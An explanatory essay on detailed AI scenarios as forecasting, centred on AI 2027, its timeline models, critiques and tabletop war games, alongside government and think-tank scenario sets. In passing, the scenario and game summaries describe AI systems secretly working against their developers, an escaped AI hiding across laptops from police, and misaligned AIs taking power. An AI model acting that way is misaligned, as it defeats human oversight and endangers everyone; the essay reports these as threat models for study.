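# Detailed AI scenarios as a kind of forecasting: how authors justify them, why some serve as a floor for comparison, and how to judge them afterwards

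## What is a detailed AI scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A detailed AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years, set out as a dated sequence of events in which companies, governments and AI systems act and react. Forecasters, civil servants and think tanks write them, mostly to work through questions that cannot be answered with a single number, such as how a rival state would respond to an American breakthrough, or how much a president would know about it. The best-known example is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

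*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. In the entry for March 2027, the company's newest AI system is Agent-3, and "OpenBrain runs 200,000 Agent-3 copies in parallel". The copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, and they quadruple the pace at which the company improves its algorithms.

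As a literal prediction, this claim has almost no chance of coming true. No company is called OpenBrain, and if a real one does run a workforce of AI programmers in March 2027, it is unlikely to have exactly 200,000 of them. But the authors do derive the figure, in a footnote, from guesses at the size of the model (about ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the share of OpenBrain's computing power that would go to running it (6%).

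Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. They tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions, which for Lifland were the timing, whether the AI systems end up with goals of their own, and how far the government gets involved. They then had to fill in smaller details, knowing that each particular choice was improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%" to the specific goals that the story's AI systems acquire. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they are "not at all confident" about the contract through which the Pentagon pays OpenBrain, and that they chose something specific "for the sake of concreteness".

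The authors are also less confident about later dates. Up to the end of 2026, they were largely extending straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. After that, AI systems in the scenario speed up the research that produces their successors, and the authors call these dynamics "inherently much less predictable". The pace of the 2027 chapters is roughly their median guess, and they think the same progress could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

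### One path or many outcomes

A scenario describes a sequence of future events, usually one path among many that its author thinks possible. A forecast states how likely an outcome is, precisely enough for someone to check later. "A 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2030" is a forecast if people agree on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, which is roughly AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. A forecaster spreads probability over every outcome, including those she thinks unlikely, so that the total is 100%. A scenario writer who thinks China has a 60% chance of stealing the model still has to choose whether the theft happens in the story.

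Scenario writers therefore have to express their doubts outside the story. AI 2027 does this with footnotes, a side panel of numbers, separate research papers with probability distributions, and a second ending. OpenBrain races on in one ending and its AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other it slows down and humanity survives. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly out of worry that a single one would make it seem more confident than it was.

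Authors in the field use "scenario" and "forecast" loosely. AI 2027 calls itself "a research-backed AI scenario forecast" on its website, meaning that it aims to be accurate. The distinction still matters, because most disputes about whether AI 2027 "predicted" something depend on whether a critic is treating it as a scenario or a forecast.

Both the story and the forecasts lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. In the racing ending of AI 2027, an AI that can replace the best programmers arrives in March 2027, one that can replace the best AI researchers in August, and superintelligence in December. These dates have attracted more attention than anything else in the document.

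### Mode and median

Explaining why the authors chose 2027 despite being unsure requires two terms from statistics. The mode of a distribution is the single most likely value. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall before or after. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Year in which the event happens | Chance | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
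|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 13% | 50% |
| 2030 or later, no single year above 12% | 50% | 100% |

The mode here is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2029, because the probabilities add up to half by the end of that year. Someone who holds these beliefs can consistently set a story in 2027 while thinking there is only a 20% chance that the event will happen that year.

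The first note in AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to AI 2027 explains that the scenario depicts "something like our mode" and that the authors' median dates for AGI were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. It slipped to 2028 shortly before publication, but the authors kept 2027 in the scenario, and all of them still considered it one of the most likely years.

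According to AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror then compared the old modal year with the output of a newer model run on median assumptions, which misrepresented how the authors' views had changed. In the invented table, the same mistake would produce a two-year "delay", from 2027 to 2029, even if nobody had changed their mind. The authors accept part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently. The headlines were right that the authors' forecasts had moved later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

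In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed to the same gap. On Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, the most likely date for AGI was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031. Harms attributes the long tail to surprises that don't cancel out. A hardware breakthrough can speed things up, but a war over Taiwan or a firm regulation can slow them down by much more. He predicted that AI 2027 would look too fast in hindsight because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

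A scenario that always follows the likeliest next step will probably be less eventful than the real world. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who goes with the best guess each month would never include one, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought that AI 2027 had probably made this mistake and that the team might have done better to include more strange events, though this would have given critics something absurd to point at.

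The phrase "the most likely scenario" is ambiguous, because which scenario is most likely can change with how finely the scenarios are described. A forecast of the year in which something will happen avoids this problem because the possibilities are already divided into years.

### What authors claim for their scenarios

AI 2027 is a predictive scenario that presents its authors' best guess. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation; they hope it does not come true. The hopeful ending fits this description less well. Lifland concedes that the humans in it get lucky, and Harms calls it an exercise in hope.

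Their second long scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, describes what should be done. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026), the news report that accompanied its release on 9 July, also described it as a prescription. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote much of AI 2027's prose and contributed to Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while every other country has to behave believably.

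Governments and think tanks mostly prefer exploratory scenarios, which come in sets of contrasting possibilities. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five futures that range from "Slow Burn", where progress fades, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and slips out of control. For the original set, drawn up in 2023, the office picked five factors that were both important and uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative, rather than the five most probable, so the method is far from forecasting. The 2026 update keeps this approach, adds job displacement as a sixth factor, and treats likelihoods as out of scope. Probabilities would be hard to assign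 anyway, because the five futures are not mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each.

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* works in a similar way. The centre, a Brussels think tank, started from two variables: whether AI quickly automates AI research or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. It wrote five scenarios, each with two endings. It chose them for variety as well as plausibility, because it wanted to give policymakers diverse starting points.

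The reports still contain some forecasts. The British report lists findings that its authors expect to hold generally, including that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and the Centre for Future Generations judges futures without disruption "unlikely". These are claims about probability, though they have no numbers, and readers can hold the authors to them in a way they can't with any one of the five stories.

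Two other kinds of scenario claim less about the path events will take. One is a conditional analysis, which focuses on what would follow from an assumption. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that software copies of human brains arrive before other human-level AI and works out the consequences. The other is an illustrative story, which focuses on the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about a fictional AI, Sable, to show one way a disaster they consider predictable might unfold.

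| Scenario | Kind | What its authors claim for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Predictive | Best guess on the large points; many details there for concreteness |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Prescriptive | What should happen, and plausible enough to aim for |
| AI Scenarios 2030 | Exploratory | "Not predictions"; no likelihoods; the real future will mix them |
| The future of AI | Exploratory | Plausible and deliberately varied starting points for policy |
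| *The Age of Em* | Conditional | What would follow if brain emulation came first |
| The Sable story | Illustrative | The ending is the prediction; the route is one invented example |

The differences matter once events unfold. If AI progress stalled next year and did not resume, AI 2027 would be wrong on its central point. The emergency that Plan A is meant to address would not arise. "Slow Burn" would start to look well chosen, although the Government Office for Science never said it was likely. Hanson's argument would be unaffected, because it depends on a condition that nobody had yet met.

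### Where the practice comes from

The modern use of the word "scenario" goes back to the RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force after the Second World War. Herman Kahn, a physicist there, spent the 1950s thinking about nuclear war, for which there was almost no record to extrapolate from. He and his colleagues wrote out step by step how a crisis might start and grow. The word came from the film business and, by the usual account, was suggested by the writer Leo Rosten. Kahn liked it because it reminded people that these were stories. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener used scenarios to show how a hypothetical situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it or help it along. They also built a "surprise-free" projection as a point of comparison, but warned that three decades without surprises would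 be very surprising. Lifland later raised a similar worry about the calm story.

Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, took the method into business and set out his reasons in two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*. He argued that forecasts are often right, because tomorrow usually resembles today, so managers learn to rely on them. They then fail at the large shifts, when a company needs them most. He proposed to separate what was already bound to happen from what was truly uncertain, and to show managers several internally consistent worlds instead of one official forecast. He judged an early attempt at Shell useless because it merely combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers no basis for decisions. In 1972 and early 1973, before the oil shock of October 1973, his team told Shell's directors that the oil-producing countries would soon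 have both the power and the motive to restrict supply, and that the comfortable future in the company's plans could happen only if several miracles occurred together.

The British and Brussels scenario sets derive from Wack's approach. Wack wanted managers to be ready for more than one future, and a single best-guess story is close to what he distrusted. Kokotajlo and colleagues have a different purpose. They want a scenario that can turn out wrong, because concrete predictions, they argue, "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". A set of five futures with no probabilities attached is hard to evaluate in this way, though a single story does little to prepare readers for other outcomes.

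Kokotajlo's approach grew out of a 2021 project at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. The group thought that many people had abstract arguments about how AI might go wrong, but few had tried to say what would happen in which year. It asked people worried about advanced AI to write vignettes, which are short, concrete histories of the future, and to criticise one another's for plausibility. Kokotajlo's contribution, "What 2026 looks like", appeared in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on, aiming for the most realistic story he could manage at that level of detail. His median for AGI was then about 2029, so the story stopped before AGI arrived. AI 2027 continues through its arrival. When it came out, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions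 that we'll get as lucky as last time".

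## How do scenario writers construct a detailed future?

Scenario writers mostly work in one of two directions. Some begin with the present and write forward, as the AI Futures Project did with AI 2027. Government offices and think tanks more often begin with several contrasting end points and work out how the world might reach each one.

### Writing forward from the present

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, the founder of an AI policy group, joined them in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. The team wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in his 2021 story, until they reached an ending, and then they scrapped that version and repeated the process.

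They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They first wrote the one in which OpenBrain races on. They then returned to roughly the same premises and wrote a second branch, which also went through several versions, because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

Writing in order makes each chapter depend on the ones before it. In the story, China steals OpenBrain's model early in 2027, which leaves the American company only a few months ahead when its staff find signs that their AI is working against them. The short lead makes slowing down look dangerous. A writer who removed the theft would have to rethink everything after it. Writing this way exposes contradictions that would go unnoticed in a list of separate predictions, but it also carries any early mistake through to the end.

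The team tried to write a hopeful ending in which people took much longer than two or three months to make their AI safe. Lifland said they could not find a version that seemed realistic, because it needed geopolitical assumptions they did not believe. He thought the attempt was valuable for that reason. Scenario scrutiny tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works, and this policy failed the test. The failure is evidence of what the team thought governments could plausibly do at the time. The team has since written such a story, in AI 2040: Plan A, by assuming that the United States makes good choices.

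Some parts of AI 2027 have more research behind them than others. Dean did much of the work on computing power early, and the team copied his figures into the story, where they were easy to adjust later. The team did not know what goals the AI would have, so they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The supplements forecasting when AI would automate coding, and how fast progress would go from there, came late. By then, moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team mostly left the dates alone. Lifland says that these two supplements mainly explain the team's reasoning, although the second did affect the spacing of the milestones.

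Over 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in technical AI work. After publication, the authors offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page.

Alternatives matter because a single path can show only that one sequence of events seems coherent to people who have looked hard for flaws in it, not how many other sequences are equally coherent. AI 2027's two endings do not help much with this because they share their first two years. Neither covers a world in which progress stalls before AI can automate research.

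Lifland and Jurkovic's *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes their earlier attempt to get many paths at once. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then read one another's scenarios and answered questions such as when they would expect superintelligence, and how likely humans would be to lose power to AI, if events followed the story up to a given stage. Readers can answer these questions without believing the whole story, which makes them a neat way to get forecasts out of a scenario.

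Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Dean later helped run a modified version for a student group. He and his co-organiser replaced the questions about other participants' scenarios with forecasts of scores on seven AI tests. They thought dropping the questions was an improvement, but that three tests would have been enough.

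### Working back from several end points

The British Government Office for Science built its 2026 scenarios from six factors, which it calls critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure and controllable it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. Each has a five-point scale, so a scenario starts as little more than six scores. "Slow Burn", for example, gets 1 for capability, adoption and job displacement, 3 for access and cooperation, and 4 for security. The writers then explain in a paragraph or so how the world reached each score, and experts test the result in workshops and peer review.

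Two scenarios can have the same score for different reasons. Capability is 1 in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and progress slows after 2028 in both. In "Slow Burn" the causes are a shortage of computing power, the limits of current AI designs and a lack of good data for many specialised jobs. In "Open Frontier" a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. The scores describe the world in 2030, and the writers have to decide how it gets there. Readers therefore learn at least two possible causes of a slowdown that the writers found plausible, but not which is likelier.

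The scales are also based on assumptions. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026, so progress doesn't stop altogether in any of the scenarios. The office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but acknowledges that cost, law or public distrust could prevent this. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see how it performs. This makes the scenarios less realistic, because ministers would almost certainly respond to the events in "Take-Off".

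Two variables sum up the Centre for Future Generations' five finished scenarios well, but the team wanted to go beyond simple two-axis frameworks. It began with 25 factors and dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash because it matters mostly through its effect on regulation. The team turned each of the nine remaining factors into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

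Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team looked at pairs and triplets of answers and threw out combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. They also excluded futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The centre says it did this because misuse matters more for policy, and that such futures are not necessarily unlikely.

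That exclusion shows why the share of scenarios in which a policy fails should not be treated as its probability of failing. A policy that fails in four of the five worlds does not have an 80% chance of failing, because the authors chose the worlds partly for being troublesome. The centre considered giving likelihoods and decided against it.

The team sorted what was left into about ten clusters and drafted each story year by year, giving several stories the same opening up to the event that separated them. Twenty outside experts then commented. The centre deliberately excluded people directly affiliated with industry. The comments led to at least one important change. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, and it added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

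The centre's scenarios are not fully independent of AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland were both among the twenty experts, and the centre generally used AI 2027's projections of computing power as a ceiling for its own. The centre also chose the numbers in its charts to fit its stories, so computing power for the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.5 a year at first in "Plateau" and 3.5 in "Take-off". The agreement between AI 2027 and the centre's fastest scenario is therefore weaker evidence than if two separate teams had reached the same conclusion.

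### Acting out the future as a game

Scenario writers can also let other people decide what the actors in a scenario do. In a tabletop exercise, people play companies, governments and AI systems and act out a future turn by turn. About 25 of these exercises informed AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project has kept running them since. It says that its version takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

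The standard game begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen it and is running its own copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Before then, they think it unlikely that any government will intervene heavily or that any company will become secure enough to keep China out. Afterwards, governments will consider extreme moves, and the organisers want to see what people do.

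In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), recorded in late July, Kokotajlo described the results of about 100 games. Most started from AI 2027 or from a version of it moved to 2028, 2029 or 2030. The organisers ask players to do what they think their character would realistically do. A game lasts six or seven turns and covers about a year.

A detailed AI scenario usually goes much like AI 2027. The United States and China race each other, American companies do the same, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries are slow to realize what is happening. The public is very angry but seldom achieves much. By the end, people have put superintelligent AIs in charge of so much that the AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

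The player in charge of the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended. If they are, the humans avoid a takeover and the players argue over who controls the AIs. If they are not, the game often ends with the AIs in power. In one game, the AIs at several companies told everyone they could that they were not confident of making their successors safe and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

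Three or four games reached a stranger position, in which an escaped AI was moving between collections of laptops on the internet while the police looked for it. The escape had frightened governments into shutting down most data centres and planning a slow, open restart together, but the United States, China or both were secretly running small projects on smuggled chips. Kokotajlo found it interesting that several groups had reached this position independently. Each game ran out of time before the situation was resolved.

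About ten games started differently, with the organisers stipulating that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. The players had to work out the details and decide whether to go through with it. Kokotajlo said that these games went much better on average, though some still failed. In roughly two, the players limited computing power without requiring companies to be open about their research, and a few years passed with little progress on safety. In the one he described in detail, a new American administration then abandoned the limits, and a misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo also remembered a game in which the AIs were safe but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

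The games are weak evidence of how likely an AI takeover is, because a player chooses the answer to the most important question. They are more informative about how people behave once the premises are in place, but the premises strongly influence that behavior. Players who begin with a stolen model, a close race and a few months until AI research is automated are likely to race. Kokotajlo said that the resemblance to AI 2027 was no coincidence, since some of the games were part of the research for it. Later games took their starting position from the scenario, which the earlier games had helped to shape.

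Moving the start to 2030 does not remove this problem, because the rest of the position stays much the same. The ten Plan A games show that changing the position itself does make a difference. They suggest that an agreement would help if leaders had already agreed in principle, but they cannot show how leaders would get that far. With only ten games, one more failure would raise the failure rate by ten percentage points, and Kokotajlo gave his counts from memory.

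The games are also limited by who plays them. AI researchers and congressional staffers know the field well, but none of them has been president during a crisis of this kind, and people who spend four hours on such a game probably take the danger more seriously than most. The game in which the AI escaped is the most useful result for a scenario writer, because the organisers had not built the escape into the starting conditions and AI 2027 contains nothing like it.

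### The model behind the dates

AI 2027 came with a statistical model of when AI would automate coding, but its authors had chosen 2027 before they had the model. In early 2024, one of them, Kokotajlo, thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, in which they have to plan, notice mistakes and recover. He guessed vastly more training on such tasks might be enough to fix this. He also could not find a test of AI ability that would still be hard after 2027 if scores kept rising.

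Better evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, which it calls the AI's time horizon. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that time horizons had been doubling at regular intervals for years.

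The April 2025 model used this trend to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. It estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder, adds a few months for costs to fall, and shortens the total because AI will be helping with the research. Repeating the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities gives a spread of dates.

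The most disputed choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The table shows how much this matters. It counts 2,000 working hours to a year and leaves out the speed-up from AI research assistants.

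| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's estimate) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's estimate) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland differed by a factor of 80 on how good an AI has to be. That difference shifts the forecast by more than two years on the exponential curve but by about eight months on the superexponential curve, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve.

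The blogger titotal, a computational physicist by training, made this the main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. titotal pointed out that the date on which the curve becomes infinite does not depend on the starting value. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work today would reach infinity on the same day, provided its first doubling also took 4.5 months. Another critic had run the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for it. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

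The existing data could not determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted closely. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves with a plausible story for each, including one in which progress soon levels off. Under these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. titotal endorsed none of them, and drew them to show that an author with a date in mind could find a plausible-looking curve to match.

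Some other complaints were about presentation. AI 2027's website showed a curve of rising time horizons that had not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative. A second, more elaborate version of the model was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table, but still said the write-up gave the wrong impression.

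Lifland defends the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds. He expects AI to eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen on an exponential curve. He also thinks that someone who can complete a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new things. To set the rate, he wrote down how difficult he thought such jumps in task length were, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast, and chose the value that fitted them best. He also gave a little weight to matching past data. This guards against choosing a rate to get a particular date, but the input is still one person's intuition. titotal has the opposite intuition about long projects, because AI learns from examples and there are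 far fewer examples of year-long jobs than of short ones.

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland said they would pay titotal a $500 bounty and fix several mistakes. They agreed that more checks against data would be welcome but did not think it feasible to check everything that mattered. They still regarded the forecast as the best available and stood by their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. By then Lifland had a revised model with medians of 2029 and 2030, which still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. A separate commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, attributes much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match the past, and judges that titotal asks for too much in several places.

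FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027's research, adapted the scenario's models and reached a later median date, 2032. According to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the team expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. The authors' dates moved towards FutureSearch's during 2025, then shifted about a year and a half earlier in April 2026.

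### What the authors changed

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, replaced the earlier model in December 2025. It still extends METR's trend, but it ties the trend to the resources that go into AI instead of to the calendar, so progress slows if companies run short of chips, money or staff. It also covers what happens after coding is automated. The next step is for AI to match the best human researchers at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

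With Lifland's median values, the old model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model predicted December 2031. The authors break down the larger gap, from January 2027 to December 2031, as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
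| New estimates of various quantities, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need, as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item was an oversight. The authors say they had not realised the old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would improve twice as fast for ever. In fact, new ideas become harder to find. The old model also had a bug in how it filled in the speed-up between present-day AI and the superhuman coder. titotal had criticised this part of the model, showing that when run backwards it implied AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI had helped researchers was 3–30%.

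The authors say these corrections changed their views more than anything that had happened in AI since April. Two versions of the model, made by the same people with much the same facts available, gave dates nearly five years apart for the story's central event.

The argument about the curve is unresolved, and the authors have gone further in the direction titotal objected to. Lifland told AXRP that he now puts about 90% probability on superexponential growth, spread over many different strengths. With Kokotajlo's settings, a purely exponential trend delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034, although using the faster doubling seen since 2024 would bring it back to 2030. The authors state that only some values in the new model rest on data and the others are "intuitive guesses", which readers can change on the project's website.

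The new model also makes a fast takeoff less likely. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and in AI 2027 it takes less than a year. The old model produced this speed because each doubling in the pace of research took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, and only 17% of simulations are as aggressive as the old model. That share rises to 35% among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. If coding turns out to be easy to automate, the rest of AI research probably will be too, so the scenario's early date makes its fast takeoff more likely. Kokotajlo is not sure about this link. He suspects that a later takeoff could be extremely fast because companies would have far more computing power by then.

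Both men adjusted the model's output by hand. Lifland moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model's output, and it had worked well. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model on dates, though he felt the milestone could not be more than five years away. He still expected basically the same sequence of events as in AI 2027, perhaps a year or two later, and with no company as far ahead as OpenBrain.

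## Why write so much detail when each detail makes the story less likely?

Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of coming true whatever happens to the others. The chance that all twenty come true is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. At 95% a step it would be 36%, and at 80% about 1%. A conjunction, meaning a set of claims that must all be true, can never be more likely than its least likely claim. Lifland put the chance that AI systems would acquire the goals they have in AI 2027 at only 10% or 20%, so by his estimate the whole story was at most 20% likely.

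This objection is usually called "burdensome details", a name given to it by Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the Sable story. According to *Burdensome details*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, every added detail "has to be pinned down by a sufficient amount of evidence", while details left open "can be summed over". For example, three companies might have chances of 30%, 30% and 20% of being the first to automate AI research by 2030. A forecaster who says only that one of the three will do it has an 80% chance of being right, while a storyteller, who has to pick one, has a 30% chance at best.

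Kokotajlo accepts the objection. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in the podcast interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (Sun, 2025) that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". In 2021, he had written in *What 2026 looks like* that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story.

### Steps that depend on one another

The 12% figure assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true of a scenario. Suppose instead that all twenty depend on whether AI progress stays fast but are otherwise independent. There is a 90% chance that progress stays fast, in which case each step has a 98% chance of happening. If progress slows, each step has only an 18% chance. Each step is still 90% likely overall (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18), but the chance that all twenty happen is now about 60%. The failures are also worse, because if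 progress slows, only about four of the twenty steps will happen on average.

When each step has a 90% chance of happening, the chance of the whole story can range from zero, if there is always at least one step that fails, to 90%, if the steps always happen together.

Kokotajlo allowed for the dependence between steps in 2021 by taking each finished year as given when he wrote the next. An author who is 90% sure of each of 20 steps, given all the earlier ones, has to multiply those numbers however closely the steps are linked, and still gets 12%. But a reader who judges each late chapter in isolation and multiplies those guesses would make the story look less likely than it is. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain's temptation to press on with an AI that seems to be working against it looks much stronger once China has stolen one of the company's earlier models.

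A story that is wrong somewhere may still be mostly right. If it has twenty independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that at least seventeen come true is about 87%. Kokotajlo is hoping for something like this when he says that what actually happens will broadly have a lot in common with AI 2027. But it matters which step fails. If companies never automate AI research, most of what follows in the story fails too.

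Leaving out everything improbable does not solve the problem. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a commentary on the authors' second scenario, says, "A scenario without any unlikely events is itself even more unlikely." Lifland has the same worry about the calm story.

### What the authors expect to gain

Scenario writers go into detail mainly because it teaches them something. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole picture makes them notice questions and connections they had missed, or realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they thought. While writing his 2021 story, Kokotajlo had to keep asking what would really happen next, which made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year until an intelligence explosion.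 Shlegeris did not know how to write even one such trajectory, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo gave Sun three examples of what he had learned. In 2021, going year by year made him think about what happens when everyone talks to chatbots. People would ask them for their opinions, companies would train them to give dull answers, and users would then demand more personality. In an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI, he realised that once one company pulls ahead, its competitors have a reason to call for safety rules and transparency. His favourite example came from a war game for AI 2027, in which players had their AIs design a working lie detector. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty. The president in the game also used it to test officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

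These are all if-then claims. Trailing companies may well call for regulation once a rival pulls ahead, even if nothing else in the scenario comes true, so the low probability of all the details occurring together does not count against the claim. A scenario can therefore contain a sound lesson even when the story as a whole is almost certainly false. This seems to me the best answer to the objection that each added detail makes the story less likely.

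The evidence that writing produces such lessons is weaker. Kokotajlo chose his examples from memory, and the lie detector example came from a game, not from writing. The same people might have had the same ideas in a long conversation.

Detail also lets others check the author later. Kokotajlo pointed out to Sun that two people who each write a single page with dates can find where their stories diverge. They might agree for three years, and then one expects an intelligence explosion while the other expects gradual economic change. They then know what they disagree about and roughly when events will settle it. He contrasted such dated pages with "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the good that AI could do. It gives no dates and assumes that the AI systems are aligned.

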